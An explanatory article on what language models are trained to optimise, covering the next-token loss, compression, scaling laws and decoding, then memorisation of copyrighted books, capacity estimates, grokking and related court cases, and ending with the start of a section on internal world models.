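# What language models are trained to optimise and which capabilities follow from it

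## What a language model is trained to do

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Software can write new text by picking continuations one after another. Large language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers set the weights in stages. The first and largest stage, pretraining, trains the model only to predict the next small piece of a text from the pieces before it.

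People disagree about how capable a model can become by training on such a narrow task. Some conclude that the models can only recombine existing text, and others that good enough prediction requires something like understanding. Both conclusions depend on exactly what the models are trained to do.

### Tokens and the chain rule

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, as the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains in an introduction to the subject. The model works with a numerical label for each token, and the full list of tokens is its vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper in which Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2, describes how they built the vocabulary by byte-pair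 encoding. This method starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together, so a common word ends up as one token, while a rare surname is split into several. Since any digital text is a string of bytes, the model can assign a probability to any text.

Nobody could estimate the probability of a whole page by counting how often the page occurs, because nearly every page occurs once. The chain rule of probability gets round this. It splits the probability of a text into a product, with one factor per token:

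p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The upright bar means "given". The first factor is the probability of the first token, the second is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the end of the text. The equation is exact. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, conclude from this that a sufficiently expressive next-token predictor can represent every possible distribution over texts. Predicting from left to right therefore doesn't rule out any kind of text in principle, even one whose writer planned the last line before writing the first. The chain rule doesn't show whether training will find the right predictor.

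### The loss

Training scores each prediction with a number called the loss. Suppose a document in the training data contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". After "is", the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 nats. The loss would be 2.30 nats for a probability of 0.1 and 4.61 nats for 0.01. It is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The nat is the unit for natural logarithms; logarithms to base 2 give bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats at every token.

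The cross-entropy loss is the average of these numbers over all positions. The chain rule makes a text's probability the product of its token probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the token losses add up to the negative logarithm of the text's probability. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the text has probability 0.04. The losses are 0.693, 0.223 and 2.303, which add up to 3.219, or −ln 0.04. Lowering the loss token by token therefore raises the probability of whole training texts. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. Here it is about 2.9, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely tokens.

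The document supplies the right answer at every position, so no person has to label anything. After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous body of text.

### Why the best prediction matches the frequencies

In real text the same words often continue in different ways. Suppose that a certain context occurs many times in the training data, and that continuation A follows it in 70% of cases and continuation B in 30%. A model that gives A the probability q and B the rest has an average loss of

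−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q). The solution is q = 0.7, so the best predicted probabilities match the frequencies.

| Probability given to A | Average loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.78 |

The training loss does not measure whether a statement is true. If a popular mistake follows a given context 70% of the time, the best prediction still gives the mistake a probability of 0.7. This is one reason models produce false statements. However, how often a claim appears depends on the whole context. A claim that is common in forum jokes may be rare in textbooks, so a model lowers its loss by using signs of what kind of document the context comes from.

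Even the perfect predictor in the table loses 0.61 nats, because the text itself is uncertain at that point. In general the loss has two parts:

loss = entropy of the text + the model's excess

The entropy is the average uncertainty that remains even for a predictor with exactly the right probabilities, so no training can remove it. The excess, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss equals the entropy plus this divergence for sequences of questions, reasoning and answers, and concludes that minimising the loss pushes a model towards the distribution of its data as far as its capacity allows.

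### Prediction as compression

A model with a low loss can also compress text into a small file, using arithmetic coding. This method divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the symbol that actually occurs, divides that part among the possible second symbols, and so on. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through the string "AIXI". Its example model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the first step keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. After A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, which narrows the interval to 0.09–0.36. The final interval's width equals the probability of the whole string, and the file is a binary number that identifies the interval. Probable text leaves a wide interval, which takes few digits to identify. Anyone with the same model can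 reverse the steps and recover the text exactly.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows that a language model can be used to compress a text into a file at most 2 bits longer than the model's total loss on that text, measured in bits. Pretraining reduces this loss, so it is a search for a good compressor, even if no one uses the model to compress files.

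Delétang and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Google DeepMind had trained mainly on text. It compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. The image format PNG reached 58.5% on the photographs, and the audio format FLAC reached 30.3% on the speech. Regularities that the model had learned from text evidently carried over to quite different data. But these figures leave out the size of the model, which the recipient also needs. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also says that a strict count must include it. Llama 2, Meta's model with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. When the model's weights were included, the compressed version was 14 times as large as the original.

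Some writers also treat compression as a measure of intelligence. Mazor and colleagues cite evidence that models which compress text well also tend to score well on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. This correlation across models does not show which abilities a given drop in loss will bring. They also prove that a good compressor yields an equally good next-token predictor if it preserves the alphabetical order of its inputs. Without that condition, the equivalence between compression and prediction fails if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which much of cryptography relies). An efficient program can then compress some sources of data perfectly, while every efficient next-token predictor stays far above the minimum loss on them.

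### How the loss falls with size and data

Larger models trained on more text reach a lower loss, and they do so regularly enough for developers to plan by it. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a formula that *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (2026) presents as a common way to capture the pattern:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and it corresponds to the entropy of the text. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, but by less and less. The constants come from fitting the formula to training runs.

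The shape of the curve depends on language as well as on the network. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how fast loss falls with data from two properties of the text alone: how quickly uncertainty about the next token drops as the context gets longer, and how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. The predictions closely matched the learning curves of two types of network on two datasets that are small by industrial standards, one of simple children's stories and one drawn from Wikipedia.

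The average loss can fall smoothly even when the loss on individual tokens drops abruptly. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a given token tended to drop in a step, and these steps had much the same shape. Many steps came early and progressively fewer came late, and together they add up to the smooth curve. A forecast of the average loss therefore doesn't predict when a model will begin to get a particular kind of token right.

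### Training on real text, generating from its own

During pretraining the model always predicts the next token from the real preceding text, a method called teacher forcing. If it gives most of its probability to "Lyon" where the document has "Paris", it incurs a loss, and the next prediction still starts from "The capital of France is Paris". Teacher forcing makes training fast because the complete text is available in advance. A passage of six tokens yields five predictions, and the computer can calculate all five at once. A mask inside the network blocks information from later tokens, so no prediction can use the token being predicted.

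During generation, no existing document supplies the correct next token. The model produces probabilities for the next token, a program picks one, and that token becomes part of the next input. If the program picks "Lyon" after "The capital of France is", every later prediction starts from "The capital of France is Lyon". *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the effect as a shift in the later probabilities away from those the correct text would have produced. Researchers call this exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to genuine text.

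A well-known argument that long outputs must fail assumes that errors are independent and that none can be repaired. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of producing 200 tokens without an error is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and it shrinks exponentially as the output gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the independence, since a transformer (the type of network in nearly all current language models) can draw on all its earlier output at each step, and error rates at some points in a sequence go down. The paper also argues that if errors simply accumulated, drawing several answers to the same question would give several failures, whereas in practice the most common answer tends to be more accurate than a single one. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply instead that a model with a 1% error rate per token is by assumption an excellent predictor, and that a program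 around it could check the output, go back and try another token. The argument therefore shows a weakness of unassisted generation but sets no upper limit on what a model can learn from prediction.

Decoding is the rule for picking tokens, and it is not part of the pretraining loss. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, and top-k sampling does so from only the k most likely tokens. Radford and colleagues used greedy decoding when GPT-2 answered questions about a document, but they used top-k sampling with k = 2 for summaries, which made the output less repetitive.

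Another setting, the temperature T, sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the output follows the model's probabilities, so in the context with the 70/30 split, continuation A comes up 70% of the time. It comes up about 84% of the time at T = 0.5, about 60% at T = 2, and always under greedy decoding. The same weights can therefore produce varied or monotonous text, and even if a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data perfectly, the text it generates may not.

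### Where the objective came from

Next-token prediction predates the language models now trained to do it. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess English text letter by letter, and told them the right letter after each wrong guess. His *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* reports that in one passage of 129 characters, the guesser got 89 right at the first attempt, with most errors at the beginnings of words and syllables. Shannon used prediction to measure English, not to train a model. He estimated that the entropy of English, given the 100 preceding letters, is between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.75 for random text in which the 26 letters and the space are equally likely. He also saw that prediction can compress text, because an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses, could restore the whole passage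 from a record of only the wrongly guessed letters.

Half a century later the task became a way to train a neural network. Earlier statistical models counted short runs of words, usually three, and had little evidence about combinations they had not seen. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) describes a network designed to generalise beyond its training text. The network learned a list of numbers for each word together with the probability of the next word, and words with similar roles acquired similar numbers. Training such a network on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" also raises the probability it gives to "A dog was running in a room", even if that sentence never occurred in its data.

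Predicting the next token became the standard training task for models that write, though this outcome was not obvious beforehand. ML Frontiers' *The Objective Wars* describes a rival task that became prominent in 2018, in which a model fills in blanks using the words on both sides. That task gave better results on the classification tests of the day and is still used for search and similar purposes. Several leading open models now also train on predicting a few tokens ahead, and some newer systems fill in many masked tokens at a time.

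Two results from OpenAI settled the matter, though present models are far beyond both. The first was GPT-2. Radford and colleagues reasoned that the web contains many accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as an English sentence beside its French translation, and that a model that can translate will predict such passages better. They trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages, with no task-specific training. When a prompt contained pairs of English and French sentences followed by a new sentence, the model supplied a translation. On BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations, it scored 5 from English into French and 11.5 from French into English, where the best system of the time that had learned without paired texts scored 33.5. These scores were poor, but they were remarkable because the developers had removed non-English pages from the data and only about 10 megabytes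 of French remained. GPT-2 also did poorly on a set of factual questions, answering 4.1% correctly, while its smallest version got less than 1% right.

GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it tasks in three ways: with an instruction alone, with one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. Its accuracy on the trivia test TriviaQA was 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and the examples only gave it more text to predict from. This effect is called in-context learning. In most of the tests, larger models benefited more from examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one that it met during training.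 The pretraining loss doesn't measure this ability directly, but the ability helps the model predict text because documents often contain patterns that a reader can pick up from the first few instances and continue.

### After pretraining

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. If a user types a question, the model may answer it or may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. To turn the base model into an assistant, developers adjust the same weights further in post-training.

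Developers usually begin with imitation. People, or other models, write good answers to a range of requests, and the model trains on these conversations with the same next-token loss as before. Raschka notes that developers may count the loss only on the assistant's replies. Because the text is different, the model's predictions now move towards the frequencies of a chosen style of answer.

In reinforcement learning from human preferences, the model writes several answers to a request and people mark which they prefer. A second model learns to score answers by predicting these preferences, and training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program scores the answer by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against tests. Both methods can therefore reward answers that don't closely resemble existing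 text.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measured one consequence of the training objective in sixteen open models, using four sets of mathematics and science questions. As a model writes out its reasoning, its probabilities usually narrow towards a single answer. In base models, this narrowing did not reliably favour the correct answer. After post-training, narrowing was generally more closely linked to correctness, though the link could weaken on problems beyond a model's ability. This is consistent with how the loss works. General pretraining links a model's confidence to correct answers only as far as its texts happen to do so, while training on correct solutions links them explicitly.

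### Objective, mechanism and product

The training objective assigns every possible model a loss, where lower is better, but it doesn't specify how the model computes its predictions. Given the text "37 + 48 =", a network can assign "85" a high probability because it has stored that sum or because its weights carry out addition. The two networks have the same loss on a document containing that line, and only a sum missing from the training data would reveal the difference. More generally, many settings of the weights can minimise the loss, and which one training reaches depends on the method used to adjust them. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* analyses this problem mathematically in a much simpler class of models. Finding out what a particular network computes, which is called its mechanism, takes experiments on that network.

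The maker of a product such as ChatGPT adds a decoding rule and hidden instructions to the post-trained weights, and often a search engine or a program that runs code. When a chatbot cites this morning's news, that information comes from the search engine and is not stored in the weights. The common remark that chatbots "just predict the next word" accurately describes the objective of pretraining. It does not explain how the model makes its predictions, because a lookup table and an adding machine could both fit that description, and it leaves out the product's later training and tools.

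## A novel stored in a model's weights: memorisation

A network can lower its loss on a text by storing it, and large language models do this with some of the books in their training data. Researchers detect this by extraction. They give a model the beginning of a passage from the training data and check whether it continues the passage word for word. A long passage almost never comes out exactly by chance, so a successful extraction is evidence that the weights hold the passage in some form. Memorisation is a broader term that also covers stored text that no known prompt brings out.

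### How to measure memorisation in a book

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025, since revised) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights can be downloaded. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used as training data. The researchers drew half of the sample at random and picked popular novels, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models, for the other half.

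The usual test of extraction has a yes-or-no result. The model continues the passage by greedy decoding, and the continuation either matches the book or doesn't. Most products draw tokens at random, however, so the same prompt can produce the book's words on one attempt and different words on the next. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculated how likely a match is. They cut each book into windows of 100 tokens. The first 50 tokens, the prefix, serve as the prompt, and the other 50, the suffix, are the text to extract. By the chain rule, the probability of the exact suffix is a product with one factor per token:

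p = p(x₅₁ | x₁ … x₅₀) × p(x₅₂ | x₁ … x₅₁) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁ … x₉₉)

Running the model once over the real passage, as in training, gives all 50 factors, so finding p doesn't require generating thousands of continuations. The factors depend slightly on the decoding rule, which in the main experiments was top-k sampling with k = 40 and a temperature of 1.

A product of 50 probabilities is small unless nearly all of them are close to 1. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, the suffix has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or about one success in a thousand attempts. To reach this threshold, the model has to give the correct tokens a probability of about 87% on average (the geometric mean). Some passages were far above the threshold. The 30-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model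 gave a 50-token continuation from *The Great Gatsby* a probability of 35%, so it would take about three attempts on average to get the exact words.

A new window starts every ten characters, so the windows overlap heavily. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 windows. Cooper and colleagues then calculated the book's coverage, the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix.

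To check that the threshold does not count lucky guesses, the researchers ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data had been collected. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near 0.1%. In one novel, the most likely of about 62,000 suffixes had roughly a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated. They also tested Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 reproduced only quotations that are common on the web, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Because the threshold is strict, the results probably understate memorisation.

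### Most books hardly at all, a few almost whole

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exceptions were the largest Llama models. An average over random passages is almost useless for judging how much of a particular book a model has memorised. When Cooper and colleagues took random passages from the whole of Books3, they could extract only about 0.6% of them from Llama 3.1 70B, yet the same model had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

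The table compares the Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Each figure is the share of the book that lies in suffixes with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
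| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Larger models generally memorised more, but size was not the only influence. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4% and 6% for two Chinese models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Newer Llama models also tended to memorise more than older ones of the same size class. Developers' training choices evidently matter a great deal, though it is unclear from this comparison which ones.

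A low figure can also mean that the prompt was too short. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the prompt grew from 50 to 800 tokens. But long stretches of Coates's book could not be extracted at any length tested, although the model had trained on it.

Even complete coverage does not mean that a model can write out the book in one go, because each window starts with 50 tokens of the real text. In continuous generation, a single wrong token could lead the model away from the book. Cooper and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3.1 70B only the start of the first chapter, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, a decoding method that follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Continuing from its own output, the model reproduced nearly all of the 304-page book. It tended to stop at the end of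 a chapter, so the researchers' program inserted the next chapter heading. The similarity to the original was 0.992, where 1 means identical. Most of the differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

They call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, cite research that also extracted long passages from commercial models without public weights.

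### Why prediction rewards storage

A suffix with a probability of 50% has a total loss of 0.69 nats, or 0.014 nats per token. In the novel from 2025, even the most likely original suffix had a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, a loss of more than 34 nats. Storing a passage of this length can therefore reduce the loss by tens of nats every time it occurs in the training data.

Storing a paragraph that a thousand web pages quote lowers the total loss about a thousand times as much as storing one that occurs once, but takes up about the same room in the weights. A model with limited room should therefore store repeated text first. The results for *Beloved* fit this prediction. The seven largest models, from four different developers, had all memorised the same two parts of the novel, and Cooper and colleagues confirmed that both contain famous lines with many copies online. Developers can reduce memorisation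 by removing duplicates from the training data. But repetition doesn't fully explain memorisation, and Cooper and colleagues say that researchers don't fully understand why models memorise some texts and not others.

Models store rare text for a different reason. Suppose a single web page gives the street address of a small museum. Knowledge of English, or of museums in general, doesn't help to predict the house number. A model can predict it the next time only if it stored the number the first time. Each such item is unimportant, but language contains so many that together they make up a considerable part of what a model has to predict. Statisticians say that a distribution with a few very common items and a vast number of rare ones has a long tail. A model can't tell during training which rare items will come up again, so to do well on the tail it must also store many items that will never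 be useful. Vitaly Feldman, a computer scientist, set out this argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization? A Short Tale about a Long Tail*.

Feldman's argument concerns predictions on new text, but the training loss is measured only on the training text. Storing a passage therefore lowers the loss even if the passage never appears anywhere else. The capacity of the weights and the amount of training on each passage limit memorisation.

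### How much fits into the weights

A model can produce a correct continuation without having memorised it. For example, a model that can add will complete sums it has never seen. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that extraction does not prove memorisation. They also point out that a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string. This objection matters for shorter or more predictable text, but it does little to weaken the results on novels, because the prompts came only from the books and the same test extracted nothing from books the models could not have seen.

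Morris and colleagues measure memorisation by compression instead, with a model's total loss on a text as the compressed size. They compare the model with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more data, which stands for general knowledge of the language:

memorised bits = bits needed with the reference model alone − bits needed with both models

In practice, the second number is the smaller of the two models' losses. If a paragraph takes 100 bits with the reference model and 60 with the model under test, the tested model holds 40 bits of information specific to that paragraph. If the paragraph takes 110 bits with the tested model, the measured memorisation is zero. The answer to a sum also adds almost nothing to the measure, because a good reference model can predict it too. Morris and colleagues call the information that both models share "generalisation".

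To measure how much a model can store, researchers trained small networks on random tokens. Random data contain no general patterns, so a network can lower its loss on them only by storing them. Each token was drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 11 bits of information, and a sequence of 64 tokens contained 704. The networks stored all of a small dataset, but as the dataset grew, the amount they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

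They then repeated the experiment with real, carefully deduplicated text from the web. The networks again stored particular texts until the dataset contained more information than the weights could hold. Beyond that point, memorisation of individual texts declined. As the dataset grew, the test loss, which measures how badly a network predicts new text, fell, rose just before that point, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. Morris and colleagues mention one possible explanation, that a network without room for separate texts has to use the same weights for what many texts have in common. With the largest datasets, extraction worked about as often on text the networks had never seen as on their training text, so the remaining successes came from general patterns.

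A comparison with a large model shows how little room there is for each token. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits

or 3.6 gigabytes. Divided among the training tokens, this comes to

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

A token of ordinary English carries several bits of information even given the preceding text, so the model cannot have stored more than a tiny fraction of its training data.

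A tiny fraction of 15 trillion tokens can still include whole books. At 8 bits per character, *The Great Gatsby* takes up about 2.2 million bits, less than one part in 13,000 of the model's capacity. Compressed to 1.3 bits per letter, the upper end of Shannon's estimate for English, it needs only about 350,000 bits, or one part in 80,000. A model has to use most of its capacity for grammar, facts and everything else that helps it to predict, but several dozen novels would take up very little space. The figure of 0.002 bits is an average, so a model could store almost nothing of most texts and all of a few.

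The capacity estimate is less certain than the arithmetic. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and the calculation above applies their estimate to a model at least 400 times as large as the largest of these. They also trained models with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters to test a formula based on the estimate, which predicts how well someone can tell from a model's loss whether a given text was in its training data. The predictions were mostly close, which supports the estimate indirectly. For today's very large datasets, the formula implies that the loss on an average text gives no usable clue about whether the model was trained on it.

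Other methods give lower figures. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that arrived at about 2 bits per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found about 0.8 bits per parameter in small two-layer networks that had to learn random answers to short inputs. At that capacity, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold about 6.3 billion bits, or 0.0004 bits per training token. Those bits would still be enough for nearly 3,000 uncompressed copies of *The Great Gatsby*, so the uncertainty about capacity doesn't affect the conclusion about books.

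### From a table to a rule

Memorisation can also be a stage on the way to a general method. The standard example is modular addition, in which counting starts again at zero after the highest number, as on a clock. With the numbers 0 to 112, the sum of 100 and 20 is 7, because 120 exceeds 113 by 7. Researchers train a small network on some of the 12,769 possible pairs and test it on the rest. A network that has memorised the training pairs answers only those correctly, while one that has learned the rule also answers the rest.

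In some runs the network first memorises a table of answers and later switches to calculating them. It soon gets the training pairs right but does no better than guessing on the test pairs. If training continues, often for many times as long, it gets the test pairs right too. Power and colleagues named this delayed improvement grokking in 2022. Nanda and colleagues later found that networks that have made the switch represent numbers as waves, so that addition amounts to a rotation around a circle.

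Song and Ye investigated when networks memorise answers before learning the rule. They mainly used modular division, a similar task, and trained networks on half of the pairs. For the numbers 0 to 112, storing the training answers one by one takes about 43,000 bits. Smaller networks with enough capacity to do this often learned the rule straight away, and only larger ones went through a stage of memorisation first.

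Song and Ye propose a race between memorising the division table and learning the rule as the explanation. They measured how long each network took to learn the rule and how long it took to memorise the same amount of random data. Memorisation became much faster as the data filled a smaller part of the network's capacity. Their fitted formula gives about 1,000 passes through the data when the table takes up 40% of the capacity, but only about 37 when it takes up 10%. A large network therefore memorises the table before it learns the rule, while a smaller one learns the rule first. The size at which the two times were equal roughly matched the size at which grokking began, though with a consistent offset. The formulas also predicted that with more than about 168 numbers, no network of any size would reliably memorise first, and tests with 197 and 199 numbers agreed.

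These are tiny networks trained on an artificial task, while a language model learns many different regularities at once. But they show that the same objective can lead a network to store answers or to calculate them, depending on its size, the amount of data and the length of training.

The difference matters when someone uses a test to judge what a model can do, because the model may have memorised the answers from its training data. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and found closely matching text together with the correct answer for 13.8% of them. This suggests only that memorisation was possible, since they could not inspect the models' training data.

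### Copy machines and statistical correlations

Memorisation is a central question in copyright disputes. Authors who sue AI companies often describe a language model as a giant copy machine that stores their works and recombines them. The companies answer that a model contains only statistical correlations and no copy of any particular work.

The measurements contradict the first account for most books. Even in Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, and a model doesn't have the capacity to store all its training text. The second account describes the weights correctly, but it doesn't settle whether the model has memorised a book. The probability of each next word in the Harry Potter book is also a statistical relationship, and in this model those relationships are strong enough to reproduce the book.

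Courts in Europe have reached opposite conclusions. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI over nine song lyrics. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics, sometimes with small changes, after simple requests such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos". OpenAI argued that ChatGPT only strings together the most likely words and doesn't always give the same answer. The court rejected this and held that both the lyrics inside the model and the lyrics in its answers were reproductions under copyright law. It also held that the German exception for text and data mining covers the preparation of training data but not memorisation in the model. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose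 its revenue from them and pay damages.

The ruling is not final, because OpenAI's appeal is still before the Munich Higher Regional Court (Hogan Lovells, *GEMA v. OpenAI*). On 31 July 2026 GEMA won a second case in the lower court, against the music generator Suno. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, which also lose some detail of the original. The law firm Reed Smith notes that this judgment is not final either.

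By contrast, the High Court in London decided in 2025 that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of photographs owned by the agency Getty Images. The Court of Justice of the European Union has yet to rule in a case that the publisher Like Company brought against Google. One question in that case, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026), is whether training on protected works is an act of reproduction. According to the legal news site Mondaq, Google argues that its model Gemini does not store or retrieve copies of articles and that any similarity is incidental.

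American courts have mostly considered whether training on protected works is fair use, a doctrine that permits some uses without the owner's consent. In 2025, judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* found that training language models was fair use, though the *Kadrey* ruling depended on the plaintiffs' weak evidence of harm to their market. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a judge rejected the defence, mainly because Ross had used the material to build a competing legal research service. Another judge allowed the *New York Times* to continue its case against Microsoft over outputs that resemble its articles. Courts have dismissed the claim that a model is automatically an adaptation of everything in its training data. When Lemley and Cooper summarised these decisions in a 2026 article, no American court had decided whether a model contains a copy of the works it has memorised.

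Evidence about extraction did play a part in *Kadrey*. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that an expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from the authors' books. This is consistent with the low figures for *Sandman Slim*, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of the book by Coates, another author in the case. Cooper and colleagues tested suffixes of 50 tokens, which contain at most about fifty words and punctuation marks, and a high probability for many separate suffixes doesn't guarantee a long continuous copy. Because the results differ so much between books, even by the same author, Cooper and colleagues argue that class actions on behalf of all authors are a poor way to decide claims about memorisation.

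If the weights count as a copy, anyone who passes on a model also passes on a copy of each book it has memorised, even if no user ever asks for the text. Llama 3.1 70B was downloaded about 105,000 times from one website in May 2025. Fair use might still protect the developers. If it doesn't, American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work, and courts can order the destruction of infringing copies.

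Lemley and Cooper think that, under present law, American courts will most likely hold that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They find this outcome unsatisfying as policy. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book but not of *Sandman Slim*. Lemley, who also worked on the study of 200 books, has represented AI companies, including Meta, in several of these cases.

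## A network trained on Othello moves: internal representations of a world

Stored text helps a model only when the same text comes up again. On new text, a model could lower its loss by working out the situation behind the words. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that good prediction depends on this in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and a reader has to solve the case to predict the next word. Sutskever called text a projection of the world and concluded that the more accurately a network predicts the next word, the better it understands the text.

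The loss rewards solving the case. If there are eight equally likely suspects, a model that can't tell them apart gives the culprit a probability of 1/8, so its loss is 2.08 nats. A model that works out the answer and gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11 nats. But the example doesn't show that training will produce such a model. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, reducing the loss on the name by two nats lowers the average by only 0.00002 nats per token, so a slight improvement in grammar could lower the loss more. There are also easier ways to guess the name than solving the case. The model may have memorised the novel or a review that gives away the ending, or it may favour the least suspicious character because that character is often the culprit in detective novels.

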